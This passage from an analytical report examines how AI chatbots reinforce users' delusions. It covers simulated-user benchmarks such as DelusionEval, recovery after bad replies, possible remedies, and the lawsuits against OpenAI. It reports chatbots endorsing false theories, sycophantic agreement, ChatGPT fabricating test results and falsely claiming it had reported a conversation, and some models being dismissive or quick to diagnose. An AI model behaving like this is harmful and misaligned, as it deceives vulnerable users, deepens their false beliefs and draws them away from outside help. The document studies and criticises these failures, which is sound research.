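The last two designs are the only ones with a complete loop, and in both the user is a language model. The test designers have to decide in advance how trusting this simulated user is, what would make it doubt, and how quickly its distress grows. These decisions affect the results. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis: A shallow investigation* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did poorly with Spiral-Bench's seeker but well with the characters Hua wrote. A simulated user based on Allan Brooks, with his constant reality checks, would differ from all of these.

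A simulated user also has no life outside the chat. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line. It then kept typing to ChatGPT-5, reporting that it was in an ambulance and later in hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively each time. A grader could count that as a successful referral. A real person might have closed the laptop and gone to bed, or argued with a brother who then took the laptop away.

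Most of these tests are also much shorter than the worst real conversations, which can run to thousands of messages. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting another, which also excluded ChatGPT's memory. A simulated user's growing enthusiasm is only text, so these tests cannot show that a person would have believed anything. They can rank chatbots by how they behave with a particular character. To find out whether the ranking holds for patients, researchers would need the patients' chat logs and health records like those Bergson and colleagues used.

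### Recovery after a bad reply

Most of these scores average over replies, which can hide the difference between a chatbot that makes a mistake and one that keeps making it. For example, one chatbot might have a 2% chance of endorsing a false theory in each reply until it first does so, and then endorse it in every later reply. Another might have a 5% chance, but always correct itself in the next reply. The first would look safer when tested on single messages, but over 100 replies it would endorse the theory about 57 times on average, compared with about five for the second.

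The first chatbot is an extreme version of the self-influence in the Stanford logs. To test for recovery, researchers would have to insert a bad reply into a conversation. They could then count how many replies the chatbot takes to withdraw the claim, and check whether it admits the earlier message was wrong or just changes the subject. They could also run the same conversation without the bad reply to see how much of the later trouble that reply caused.

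*DelusionEval* comes closest to such a test, since the new model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. That comparison overstates any new model's improvement, because the researchers chose the excerpts for their bad replies. When they reran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, it scored 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline. But another model made the earlier mistakes, and the test stops after one reply, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 would stick to its correction if the user objected.

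### Results for the newest models

Newer models generally do better, but the improvement is uneven. In *DelusionEval*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 showed attachment and similar relationship behaviour in 27.0%, twice the rate of the smaller Haiku 4.5. 404 Media describes a separate 116-turn test in which GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

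None of these tests covers a model released in the second half of 2026. The most recent models tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers report their own safety tests of new models in system cards, but these results, like those of API tests, may not match what users see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card explains that the company tests the base model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, a sensible precaution to make sure that the model is safe by itself.

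### Correcting facts, warning users and agreeing less

Correcting the user's facts is the obvious remedy for a false statement, and it can stop a chatbot from inventing test results, as ChatGPT did for Brooks. But a selection of true statements can still mislead, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails. Psychiatrists are trained to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief.

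Aquilina and colleagues tried to get four open models to do the same by adding a step before each reply. When a model first assessed the user's distress, its odds of enabling harm fell to 0.36 of the usual level with users who were distressed but not deluded. With deluded users, the odds were 2.69 times higher, or about 0.97 of the usual level. The only step that significantly reduced support for delusions was to assess whether the user was deluded and then write a recommendation for how to respond.

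This depends on spotting the delusion, which the weaker models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed. A separate classifier might help. It did for Shimgekar and colleagues, who gave the chatbot the user's latest score and told it only to respond "accordingly". Both results come from simulated users.

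Warnings have less support. The labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not significantly change what people concluded about their own quarrels.

Reducing agreement is more promising, though the kind of agreement matters. Aquilina and colleagues looked at runs of replies in which the chatbot accepted the user's premise. Longer runs were associated with fewer suggestions of help for deluded users (r = −0.44) but slightly more for distressed users (r = +0.26). Emotional validation was associated with fewer suggestions in both groups. Developers who want to prevent spirals should probably start by making chatbots less likely to accept users' premises, although these correlations can't prove that accepting them led to fewer suggestions of help.

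A chatbot can also become too cold or too quick to diagnose. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, though graders agreed poorly on this measure. Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's reaction on day 3 premature. Somebody who mentions a strange coincidence after a bad night and is immediately told to see a psychiatrist may move to a friendlier chatbot.

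### Starting again

If a long transcript sustains a false theory, starting a new conversation might weaken the theory. *DelusionEval* supports this indirectly. Adding 350 earlier messages to the input raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of the effect of length remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot in the earlier messages had shown the same behaviour.

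However, a restarted chat should not carry over a summary of the old one. Aquilina and colleagues also had models summarise the conversation before replying. The odds of suggesting help fell to 0.61 times the usual level, and support for delusions seemed to rise, perhaps because each summary repeated the delusion. Memory features may pose the same risk, because they carry a similar summary into the next chat.

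Ending the conversation is a more drastic step, which Claude Opus 4.1 took on day 30 of the script by Sterna and colleagues. Anthropic had added this ability for the model's welfare, not the user's. A new chat resets only the chatbot, and a user who still believes the theory can paste it back in. Both a fresh chatbot and a neutral question helped Brooks, so a prompt that suggests such a question might help more than an empty chat window.

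### Sending the user to other people

Referral is the only one of these remedies that brings in somebody outside the conversation. Chatbots vary widely in whether and when they offer it. On the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o's suggestions of help peaked on the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the simulated user got worse. In the 30-day script, Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help only once, on day 3. GPT-5.1 Instant had settled on a clinical view of the user by day 21 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Instead, it offered a lot of reassurance, which made the chatbot itself the source of support.

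None of these studies measured whether real people follow such advice. The reported cases suggest that it matters who the other person is. Brooks dismissed his brother. Programmers changed Joe Alary's mind, which a psychiatric ward had not done. Ms. A, however, needed a hospital. For a person with a supposed discovery, "show the code to a programmer who doesn't know you" may be better advice than "talk to someone you trust".

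A reasonable developer would combine several of these measures. The test evidence is strongest for recognising a delusion and responding to it as one, and weakest for a warning label.

### The claims against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI include three kinds of claim, each of which treats the conversations differently. Jacob Irwin, another ChatGPT user, sued in California, whose law illustrates how these claims work.

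A claim of deceptive practice is closest to the deceiver-target model. A business practice can break California's unfair competition law if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive. A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. The law fits false advertising about what a chatbot can judge, and perhaps ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported Brooks's conversation. It fits Brooks's theory of numbers less well, because OpenAI never told the public anything about the theory.

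A claim of defective design does not require a deceiver. The plaintiff can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use, or that the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits. A user who contributed to the false belief can make this claim without showing which ideas came from them and which came from the chatbot. The comparison by Kirgis and colleagues could support the claim, because ChatGPT-5's better results on the same prompts suggest that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could answer that memory and a warm manner benefit most users, or that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service and not a product.

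A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known. OpenAI withdrew its over-flattering update in April 2025, shortly before Brooks's long conversation, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk. The company could cite research on warning labels to argue that a warning would have changed nothing, but the plaintiffs could cite the same research to argue that the company should have changed the design instead.

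All three claims also require proof that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and the evidence is weakest on this point. The tests measure the chatbot's replies, not whether users become ill, and the chat logs can't prove causation. For any one plaintiff, dated messages and medical records will probably matter more than a benchmark score.

The claims remain unproven. In May 2026, Aquilina and colleagues, who used published cases to build their simulated users, noted that no court had ruled on the allegations in Irwin's complaint. In August, *DelusionEval*, which OpenAI and Google helped fund, still described the suits only as allegations. OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT had improved since Brooks's conversations with it. The company went further in a November 2025 filing in the suit by Adam Raine's parents, attributing the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

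In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand safeguards against sycophancy and what they called "delusional outputs", and to ask for independent audits. Their phrase places the delusion in the chatbot's messages, which makes enforcement easier because an auditor can count bad outputs. But a company could reduce that count and still have a chatbot that recovers badly from the few it produces. Reducing the count would be less likely to satisfy an audit that followed whole conversations.

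### Whether the user's part lessens the developer's duty

OpenAI's argument about misuse raises the question of whether a developer owes less to a user who helped create his own false belief. It might seem to owe him less if he supplied the idea, pressed the chatbot for more and ignored his family. This question rarely arises in the deceiver-target model, because victims of fraud, even careless ones, don't usually help to write the lie.

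This is partly right. Adults are entitled to explore strange ideas, and a chatbot that treated every odd theory as an illness would insult its users and be of little use to novelists. The developer often can't tell whether a user is writing a story or stating a belief. In *DelusionEval*, the Qwen model often justified its replies as fiction, reasoning in one case that it was not really sentient but was "alive" within the narrative. A user who deliberately presents his belief as a story to get round a refusal makes the developer's job harder, and it would be strange to hold the developer fully responsible for the result.

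There is also a case for holding the developer responsible when a user helps build a false belief. A chatbot works by building on what people type, so its developer can expect some of them to type false, grandiose or frightened things. Similarly, a carmaker can't excuse a weak seat belt by saying the driver caused the crash, because seat belts are made for crashes. The developer also sees patterns across millions of conversations that a user can't see in his own. Users who are manic or haven't slept need protection most, and they are also the least able to stop contributing to the belief.

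The law can partly separate whether a product is defective from how much its user is at fault. In California, a jury can find a product defective and still reduce the damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If the jury put the total harm at $1 million and the user's share at 20%, the company would owe $800,000. The company would still have the same duty to design for foreseeable users.

That seems roughly right for these cases, provided that contributing to a belief does not automatically count as fault. Brooks made the first remark about numbers and time, but he was not careless in doing so. A user who understood a clear warning and then worked to get around it would have a weaker claim. Ms. A also pressed ChatGPT after it resisted, but she was ill and had hardly slept, so a court would have to consider how able she was to stop.
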